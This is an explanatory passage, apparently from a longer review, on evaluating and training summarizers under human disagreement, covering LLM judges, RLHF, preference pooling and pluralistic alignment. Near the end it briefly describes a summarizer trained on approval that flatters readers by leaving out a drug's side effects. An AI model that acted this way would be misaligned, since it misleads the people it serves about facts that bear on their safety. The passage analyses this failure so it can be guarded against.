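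*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a rater thinks more than one answer is reasonable. In a *forced choice*, the rater must pick one. The alternative is to ask for a *response set* of every answer the rater considers reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, the set can be "yes", "no" or both.

Their model separates three influences on the ratings that evaluators observe:

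O = F × E × θ

θ gives the share of raters who really hold each response set, so it contains the real differences between people. E gives the probability that a slip, such as misreading the item, turns one response set into another. F gives the probability that someone with a particular response set picks each single answer when forced to choose. O is the resulting distribution of answers. Many combinations of θ and F produce the same O, so forced choices alone can't reveal what people found reasonable.

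In an invented example, ten people judge whether a summary is relevant to a family doctor. Four would accept only "yes", two only "no", and four either answer. We also run two model judges ten times each.

| | Only "yes" | Only "no" | Either | Forced choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 2 | 4 (all pick "no") | 4 yes, 6 no |
| Judge 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 (all pick "yes") | 8 yes, 2 no |
| Judge 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 4 yes, 6 no |

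Judge 1 has the same views as the people but decides close cases differently. Judge 2 rules out "yes" three times as often as the people do. An evaluator who sees only the forced choices would select judge 2, because its answers all match the people's.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The judge they selected by its agreement with forced choices performed up to 31 percent worse than the judge they selected using response sets. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume various rates at which people would have accepted a second answer. The experiments show that the usual check can select a poor judge, but how often this happens in practice depends on rates that nobody has measured for these datasets.

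The researchers recommend first making the instructions clearer, such as by adding a precisely defined "tie" option. If ambiguity remains, evaluators should collect response sets. Evaluators who already have forced-choice ratings can have people rate a small part of the data both ways and use those ratings to estimate F. But response sets don't remove slips, and a careless rater may accept everything.

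The same idea works for content selection. Each of the five people in the drug trial example made one selection, but some might have accepted other selections too. Suppose the doctors would accept only ABC, both researchers would accept ABD or ACD, and the journalist would accept ABE or ABC. Model 1's selection, ABD, was the first choice of only one of the five people, but two would accept it. Three people would accept ABC, but neither researcher would.

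Nobody could list every acceptable selection for a long text, but people could mark which units are essential and which are interchangeable. For example, a doctor might say that a summary of a study must include the result and the side effects, and that the one remaining place can go to either the patients or the study design. We need this information to tell an error from a valid alternative, and a single finished summary doesn't provide it.

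### Scoring for a particular reader

All these methods can still produce one score for a group whose members need different things. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure how well a system adapts to individuals. EGISES, which Patel and colleagues used in their headline tests, compares only how far apart the summaries for different readers are. PerSEval, a later measure, also penalizes summaries that don't resemble what their own reader wanted, so a model can't do well by giving two readers each other's summaries. Both measures require a summary written by each reader, which few real users would provide.

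*Information Satisfaction* examined whether existing scores can show how well a summary meets one reader's needs. The researchers began by altering summaries of scientific papers and checking whether the scores changed as they should. They used 50 papers from each of four collections and made five kinds of change:

| Change to the summary | What a good score should do |
|---|---|
| Add up to five sentences from unrelated papers | Fall |
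| Build the summary up one sentence at a time | Rise |
| Lengthen it without adding information | Stay the same |
| Shorten it without losing information | Stay the same |
| Rewrite it for a student, journalist or expert | Fall |

No score passed every test. ROUGE and BLEU fell when the researchers added irrelevant sentences, but they also tended to fall as a summary became more complete. The larger of two model judges, Llama 3.3 70B, mostly gave higher scores to more complete summaries, while the smaller, Prometheus 7B, did not. Prometheus also rated summaries as more informative after the researchers rewrote them for a different audience.

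Some of these failures are more serious than others. A score that falls as a summary gains relevant content is a bad measure of content. The length tests compared only two versions of each summary, so the correlation could only be −1, 0 or 1, and even a tiny change in the score counted as a failure. The researchers also checked whether scores stayed within 5 percent, which is a more sensible test. ROUGE still failed, but the Llama judge's scores for relevance and for consistency with the source passed.

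The audience test is the hardest to interpret. It measured whether scores fell steadily across the rewritten versions, but the rewrites for a student, a journalist and an expert are not increasing amounts of the same change. Also, many of the original summaries were abstracts already written for experts, so a rewrite for experts shouldn't necessarily have scored lower.

### Twenty readers with real questions

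In the second part of the study, readers judged the summaries themselves, so nobody had to guess what an audience wants. Twenty volunteers, including nurses, students and scientists, each asked up to eight questions about their own work. For each question, a search retrieved ten paper abstracts, which Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1 each summarized once with the reader's profile and once without. The reader ranked the four summaries in a knockout tournament and could reject both summaries in a pair. The volunteers completed 140 sessions.

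Readers preferred DeepSeek's summaries, which won 73 percent of the finals that had a winner. Personalized summaries won 63 percent of those finals, but that figure includes finals between two personalized summaries, which a personalized summary was bound to win. When a personalized summary was compared with a non-personalized one, it won 58.5 percent of the 248 comparisons that had a clear winner.

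The researchers then used a statistical model to account for which system had written each summary. When DeepSeek had written both summaries, the probability that the reader would prefer the personalized one was about 65 percent (odds of 1.86 to 1). The uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent interval from just over 50 percent to 77 percent. Personalization probably helped, but not in every case, and giving a model a reader's profile does not guarantee that it will choose what the reader needs.

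Llama's summaries were less popular with or without a profile, so the results don't establish the researchers' suggestion that Llama was worse at personalizing. The same statistical model implies that readers would prefer a personalized Llama summary to a generic one about 58 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for DeepSeek, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

Automatic scores barely predicted which summary a reader would choose. Krippendorff's alpha between the scores and the readers' choices averaged 0.05 for traditional methods, −0.02 for the Prometheus judge and −0.09 for the Llama judge. The highest alpha for any single score was 0.17. The researchers also designed two scores that use the reader's profile. One measures how much of a summary is relevant to the reader, and the other measures how much of what the reader needs is in the summary. Both had alphas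 below chance with either judge, between −0.15 and −0.09. The researchers attribute this to the scores relying on a model's guess about what the reader needs, weighting every need equally and leaving out what the reader already knows.

These results are a reason for caution about the particular scores, but weaker evidence about automatic scoring in general. The readers' questions had no human reference summaries, so the researchers used the titles of the retrieved papers as the reference for ROUGE and similar methods. A good answer to a nurse's question may share few words with ten titles. The judges were also much weaker than the best models of 2026, and Llama judged its own summaries along with those of a competitor that readers preferred.

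### Should readers agree with one another?

Most studies measure agreement between annotators to check the quality of their data. *Information Satisfaction* rejects this check because the right answer depends on the reader. A nurse and a materials scientist should disagree about the same summary if it helps only one of them. The researchers argue that agreement would be a sign that their method had failed to detect individual needs. For quality, they relied instead on recruiting people who had real questions.

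They are right that low agreement would not discredit the data, but neither would high agreement, because some summaries are better for almost everybody. Their readers had different backgrounds and asked different questions, yet mostly preferred the same model.

Without a check on reliability, we also can't tell how well a perfect score could have done. Asking each reader to repeat some comparisons a few weeks later would help, since it tests consistency without requiring different readers to agree. Suppose each reader picks their preferred summary 80 percent of the time. They would make the same choice twice in 68 percent of cases (0.8² + 0.2²), and a score that always identified the preferred summary would have an alpha of about 0.6. If an alpha of 0.6 was possible, the observed values near zero would be a clear failure of the scores. If readers repeated their choices only about half the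 time, as expected by chance, no score could have predicted those choices, and the two summaries would probably have been about equally useful.

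## Training a model on one reference, on many, or on a stated reader

Developers use people's summaries to train models as well as to score them. The training target can be a single reference, the whole distribution of people's selections, or the selections of a stated kind of reader. A model that has learned one of these targets perfectly can still look wrong when scored against another.

### The three objectives

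During training, a developer adjusts a model to make a quantity called the *loss* as small as possible. Let p(S | x) be the probability that the model makes selection S from text x. The losses for the three targets are:

1. One reference, S*: −log p(S* | x)
2. The selection distribution, where h(S | x) is the share of people who chose S: −Σ h(S | x) log p(S | x)
3. A stated reader, r, where w(r) is the share of readers of that kind: −Σ w(r) Σ h(S | x, r) log p(S | x, r)

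*On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023) describes training on one reference as the standard way to train a summarizer. The loss is then lowest when the model always makes the reference selection, which in the invented drug trial is the most common choice, ABC. Training on the selection distribution instead uses a *soft label*, which records how often people gave each answer, rather than a *hard label*, which records only one answer. The loss is then lowest when the model chooses ABC 40 percent of the time and ABD, ACD and ABE 20 percent each. If the reader is stated, the model should always choose ABC for a doctor and ABE for a journalist, and split its choices between ABD and ACD for a researcher.

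The next table compares the three ideal models on the five people's selections, by overlap (the share of units in common) and by loss.

| Model | Average overlap | Average loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses ABC | 0.80 | Infinite |
| Chooses as the five people do | 0.73 | 1.92 |
| Chooses as people of the stated kind do | 0.93 | 0.40 |

Always choosing ABC gives a higher overlap than varying as people do, because ABC shares at least two units with everyone's selection. Overlap therefore favors consensus. But the loss favors variety, and it is infinite for a model that always chooses ABC, because such a model gives zero probability to the selections that three of the people made. A model that chose ABC 90 percent of the time and divided the rest equally among the other three selections would have an overlap of 0.79 and a loss of 3.0 bits.

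Knowing the reader improves both figures, but the example makes this look too easy because it has only one journalist. Another journalist might have chosen something else.

A model trained on one reference per text can still learn the range of selections people make. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) explains that training on one randomly drawn human label per pass through the data has, on average, the same objective as training on the soft label. By the same reasoning, a model could learn the mix of selections from thousands of similar trial reports, each summarized by a different person. If every reference came from one person or from a majority vote, the model would learn a single way of selecting. In examples from *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), models trained on hard labels put nearly all their probability on one answer even when people had disagreed, while models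 trained on soft labels reproduced the spread of human answers.

### Why units can't be learned one at a time

A simpler approach would be to learn how often people keep each unit, then include each one independently at that rate. In the drug trial, the rates are 100 percent for A, 80 for B, 60 for C, 40 for D, 20 for E and 0 for F. D and E would then appear together 8 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.2), although nobody chose both. The model would also keep the wrong number of units 57 percent of the time.

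Discarding selections of the wrong length would not fix this. ABC would make up 54 percent of the rest, instead of 40 percent, and ABE would fall from 20 percent to 9. About 5 percent would be ACE or ADE, which nobody chose. Those two might be good summaries, but we can't tell from the rates for single units.

The model therefore has to learn probabilities for whole selections. Language models can do this because they generate text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on what came before. For example, after including A and B, a model can add C half the time, D a quarter of the time, and E a quarter of the time, then stop.

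### Rewarding agreement

Many developers train a model with *reinforcement learning*, which makes outputs with a high reward more likely. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the *base model*, the version they started with. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the resulting probabilities, here written for selections:

p(S) ∝ base(S) × exp(β × reward(S))

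A larger β means a weaker penalty, so the reward matters more. Suppose the base model makes each selection as often as the five people do, and the reward is a selection's average overlap with theirs. The reward is then 0.80 for ABC, 0.73 for ABD, and 0.67 for ACD and ABE.

| Selection | Base model | β = 10 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 40% | 66% | 98% |
| ABD | 20% | 17% | 2% |
| ACD | 20% | 9% | Under 0.1% |
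| ABE | 20% | 9% | Under 0.1% |

The journalist's selection almost disappears, even though its reward is only 0.13 lower than ABC's. The journalist need not have made a mistake for this to happen. An evaluator who found that the model never mentions funding might conclude that the model had misjudged the text, when training had only penalized a minority choice.

### Learning from comparisons of summaries

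In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, the reward comes from people's preferences between outputs rather than from overlap with a reference. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early attempt to apply this to summaries, found that its authors and the people they hired agreed only 38 percent of the time on which of several summaries of a Reddit post was best.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out to fix this mismatch. They worked at OpenAI and used the following steps:

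1. Hired labelers compare two summaries of the same Reddit post and choose the better one.
2. A separate *reward model* learns to give the preferred summary a higher score. Its loss is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the preferred summary, r₂ is the score of the other, and σ turns the difference into a probability.
3. The summarizer learns to write summaries that score well, with a penalty for drifting from a version trained on human references.

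Labelers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human references 61 percent of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times as large that had only imitated references 43 percent of the time. The references were the posters' own summaries of their posts, so this is another case where departing from a reference was often an improvement. Part of the advantage came from length, because the trained models wrote longer summaries.

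Stiennon and colleagues also recorded how often people chose the same summary from a pair, where guessing would give 50 percent:

| Who | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Labelers with researchers | 77% |
| Researchers with one another | 73% |
| Labelers with one another, in the training data | 72% |

The figures for researchers come from summaries by a single model. Agreement rose to about 95 percent in the cases the researchers discussed with each other. Some of that increase may come from researchers correcting slips, and some from one person giving way to another.

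Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent. If each labeler independently matched the researchers 72 percent of the time, the majority would match them 81 percent of the time. The shortfall suggests that some comparisons were hard for everyone or that the labelers shared preferences the researchers didn't have. The team still usually collected only one label per comparison to cover more comparisons, and those single labels can't show whether other labelers would have disagreed.

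The high agreement between labelers and researchers comes partly from how the team chose and trained the labelers. The stated goal was summaries that were as good as possible by the researchers' own judgment. The researchers kept labelers who agreed with them often enough, gave labelers feedback, and dismissed the lowest performers. This is prescriptive annotation, and it suits a team that knows what it wants. The team also specified a reader in the instructions, someone who sees the summary but not the post. But it didn't specify what that reader wanted the summary for, so labelers still had to decide which facts mattered most.

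### Pooling preferences from different readers

The reward model gives each summary a single score for all readers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what this score means when preferences depend on information missing from the training data, such as the annotator's identity. The paper calls this information *hidden context*.

In one hypothetical example, a chatbot advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer answers that skip the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. A model trained on their feedback will mention the grant less often. This makes the answers slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need the money. The training data can't reflect this imbalance because each comparison records which answer a person preferred, but not by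 how much.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons of random pairs, the reward model ranks options by their *Borda count*. This is the average share of people who prefer an option to each of the others. The ranking can therefore depend on which other options are available. Suppose that three researchers and two patients rank summaries of the drug trial as follows:

- Researchers: ABD, then ABC, then ABF
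- Patients: ABC, then ABF, then ABD

If developers compare only ABC and ABD, ABD wins by three votes to two. If they add ABF, ABC's average share of the votes is 0.7, because two of the five people prefer it to ABD and all five prefer it to ABF. ABD's average is 0.6, because three people prefer it to each of the others. The reward model now scores ABC higher than ABD, although people's preferences haven't changed.

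A reward model trained on pooled comparisons still ranks options by their average benefit if hidden context only adds the same kind of random noise to every option. But side effects may matter enormously to a patient and only slightly to a researcher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in such cases no method can reliably recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

Their alternative, *distributional preference learning*, predicts a range of scores for each option. They tested it on conversations that people had judged by either helpfulness or harmlessness, without telling the model which. The method could detect that the combined judgments followed different standards. One version attributed 47 percent of the variation in scores to hidden context in the combined data, compared with 11 percent in the helpfulness data alone and 23 percent in the harmlessness data alone.

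A developer can also use the low end of the range as the reward, which penalizes answers that do very badly by some standard. In the same study, ordinary training on the combined data produced a reward model that preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 25 percent of the time, and this method reduced that to 13 percent. A similar reward could stop a summarizer from dropping side effects that a minority of readers badly need to know about, but it would also give one very demanding annotator a lot of influence.

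### Keeping other selections available

A model that favors one selection by default may still be able to make others on request. Dierking and colleagues tested whether training on one view damages this ability. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. In each run, every correct answer reflected the same side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism.

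The models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they became worse at answering from the opposite side when told to, and usually they could no longer identify which answer fitted that side. For Llama 3.1, both abilities fell almost to zero, then recovered to over 90 percent after a little practice at matching answers to views. The practice questions closely resembled the test questions, which may explain part of the recovery.

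The training was deliberately one-sided, and the models chose between answers instead of writing summaries. Still, the result suggests that a summarizer trained only on summaries for doctors might produce ABC for a researcher because it can no longer identify what a researcher needs. Tests that never specify a reader would not reveal this problem.

To keep several views in use, Dierking and colleagues add a second penalty. The model maximizes

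average reward − (1/β) × KL(model, base) − (1/η) × KL(views expressed, target)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence in Peyrard's formula, measures how far one distribution departs from another. The developer sets a target for how often each view should appear, and a smaller η enforces it more strictly. In the drug trial, we can treat each selection as a view and use the five people's choices as the target. With η at 10, ABC never exceeds 66 percent and ABE never drops below about 9 percent, however large β becomes.

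In a first test, the method moved an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's answers closer to the target while still raising the reward. But the method needs one language model to decide which prompts call for several views and another to classify the answers, and errors by either would affect the training.

### Can models predict how people will disagree?

A model trained for a stated reader would have to predict what new readers would choose, unless each of them supplied summaries. The closest large test uses labels instead of summaries. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 15 teams predicted people's judgments on four datasets. One task was to predict the distribution of labels for each item, and the other was to predict each annotator's label.

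The next table gives the errors for individual annotators. The figures for irony and sentence pairs are error rates. The figures for the other two datasets are average distances from the annotator's answer, as a share of the rating scale.

| Dataset | Annotators | Always the most common label | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, in nine languages | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
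| Sentence pairs (VariErr) | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 |
| Paraphrases | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 |

The gains were largest on the two datasets where the same four people had labeled everything, so systems had hundreds of examples from each person. The best systems on these datasets also used the annotators' written explanations. On irony, only the winning team did reliably better than always guessing the most common label.

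The three highest-ranked teams first predicted each person's label, then combined the predictions into a distribution. This supports modeling readers individually, even when the goal is to describe a group. The winning team found that examples of a person's past labels helped greatly, while demographic details made almost no difference. Some smaller models benefited from demographic details, especially nationality and ethnicity.

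Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data. The competition therefore shows that systems can learn some people's habits, but not that they can predict a new reader's choices.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, asked models to estimate what share of people would apply a label. The five datasets covered hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers, and the models had 8 to 671 billion parameters. They compared ordinary chat models with DeepSeek-R1 models, trained to reason on problems with checkable answers.

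On items where at least a third of people disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models did better than the chat models in only 18 percent of 50 matched comparisons. Asking the chat models to think step by step improved their estimates in 70 percent of comparisons, so reasoning itself was not necessarily the problem. In a small sample of their answers, the reasoning models usually assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way.

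A weakness of the test on divided items is that a model could beat the reasoning models without identifying which items divide people. The true share was always between a third and two thirds, so a model that answered "half" every time would be off by at most 17 percentage points. The reasoning models were off by an average of 22 to 29 points, depending on the dataset and prompt, so they evidently predicted close splits too rarely.

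A random sample of items is better for testing that. On such samples from five datasets, the best correlations between predicted and actual disagreement ranged from 0.18 to 0.46. Small models trained on thousands of human labels did better on four of the five. These results are from early 2025 and stronger models may do better now, but they suggest that direct evidence of people's choices is hard to replace.

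The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant may make it worse at predicting how people respond. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well open models predict the responses of 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Assistant versions did worse than their base models. In the Qwen family, the average gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

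These effects are small, and pressing a key in an experiment is very different from summarizing. The decline also isn't inevitable, since a model trained on human responses became better at predicting people in new experiments. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) describes another training method, meant to preserve the range of possible answers. Its models had lower prediction loss than the original text predictors in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons.

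### What pluralism asks of a single summary

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to represent different views:

- *Overton pluralism*: the model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that people consider acceptable.
- *Steerable pluralism*: the model answers from a particular perspective when asked.
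- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

A summarizer returns one text of limited length, so it can't easily achieve Overton pluralism. In the drug trial, people's selections together cover A, B, C, D and E, but the summary has room for only three units. A longer summary could include all five. *One Reference or Many?* (Chitale, Shetye and colleagues, 2026) tried something similar by merging all the human reviews of a scientific paper into one training target. It compared this with training on each review separately and with training on only the most confident reviewer's review.

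Thirty machine-learning researchers ranked reviews generated by four methods for coverage. The model trained on merged reviews had an average rank of 1.70, where 1 is best, while the others averaged 2.51 to 2.98. Its reviews included more of the words found in the human reviews, but because they were longer, a smaller share of their words matched. Merging therefore works by relaxing the length limit that forces people to choose what to include. This helps a reader who wants every criticism of a paper, but not a doctor who has time for only three facts.

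After training on each review separately, the model scored slightly lower on one word-overlap measure (39.7, against 41.2 without training) and slightly higher on a measure that compares meanings. Neither measure shows whether the model learned the range of human reviews, because each compares a single output with people's reviews.

Under distributional pluralism, the model would vary its summaries as the five people do, so a doctor would get ABC only 40 percent of the time and the journalist's selection 20 percent of the time. Few doctors would accept this, even though it reflects the group fairly. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism mainly for simulating or studying a population, and note that randomness is undesirable when a model's behavior needs to be tightly controlled.

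The target could instead apply across many texts, as in the method by Dierking and colleagues. A fifth of all trial summaries might then mention funding. Ideally, these would be summaries of the trials where funding matters most, such as those paid for by the drug's manufacturer. But an overall target doesn't specify which trials those are.

Steerable pluralism fits summaries best because it lets the model serve the person reading. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalization as a form of it. A model can also combine the approaches. *PolyAlign* (2026) proposes matching the distribution of human responses within each kind of interaction rather than across all of them. A model could similarly learn one range of selections from researchers and another from doctors. If the user doesn't say who the reader is, the model could ask or offer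 a longer summary.

### What the richer targets cost

The most obvious cost is annotation. If it takes about 20 summaries of a text to score others reliably, as the factoid studies estimated, three kinds of reader would require 60. *Large-Margin Learning of Submodular Summarization Methods* (2011) compared training on four human summaries per set of documents with training on one. The ROUGE-1 score rose only from 0.401 to 0.407, which could be chance, and the paper suggests spending the money on more documents instead. That may improve average scores, but the experiment did not measure whether the extra references helped the system serve different readers.

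Researchers can reduce the cost by choosing what to annotate next, a practice called *active learning*. It usually assumes that every item has one true label and that annotators supply it without error. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing the annotator as well as the item. For summaries, the most useful addition might be a journalist's summary of a report that only doctors have summarized so far.

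A model that learns the human distribution also learns people's slips. If two in five people overlook a death in a trial report, a model that matches their selections perfectly will omit it 40 percent of the time. Stiennon and colleagues similarly criticized imitation because it rewards a model for reproducing poor human summaries along with good ones. Always taking the model's most probable output removes many rare slips, and in their tests this gave better summaries than random sampling. But it also removes legitimate minority choices. The model that learned the mix of selections in the drug trial would go back to choosing ABC every time.

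Serving a stated reader avoids some of this, but often nobody states one, so the model has to guess. Binz and colleagues gave models details such as participants' age, nationality and education. These details improved or worsened the models' predictions of individuals by at most 0.02 standard deviations. A reader's job and purpose may be much more informative, but profiles often omit them.

Past behavior seems to help more in predicting a reader's broad interests than in predicting which sentences matter to them. *Selection, Not Salience* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) tested whether a reader's own history predicts their highlights better than another reader's history does. It improved ranking accuracy by 0.12 to 0.17 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for choosing which documents to highlight, but by at most about 0.02 for ranking sentences within a document. Using personal history to reorder sentences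 that other readers had highlighted gave worse results than ranking them by popularity.

The researchers used a simple measure of similarity, so a better method might find more in the same histories. Systems such as the one in *Comparative Personalization for Multi-document Summarization* (2025) compare documents by a user with similar ones by other people to infer what the user usually focuses on. But even an accurate account of someone's usual focus can mislead, because a researcher who normally wants the study design may be reading a particular report as a patient.

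Training on readers' approval can also produce summaries that tell readers what they want to hear. A patient who hopes a drug will work may prefer ABF to ABC because an explanation of the mechanism is more reassuring than a list of side effects. A model rewarded for that preference would learn to leave out the side effects. Approval also doesn't show that a summary has informed anyone. *ReLay* found no clear correlation between how highly people rated health summaries and how well they understood them.

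A severity rule that requires the main result and the side effects would limit this risk. A patient who likes explanations would then get ACF but might rate it lower than ABF, so the reward would have to penalize omitting the side effects by more than the difference in ratings.
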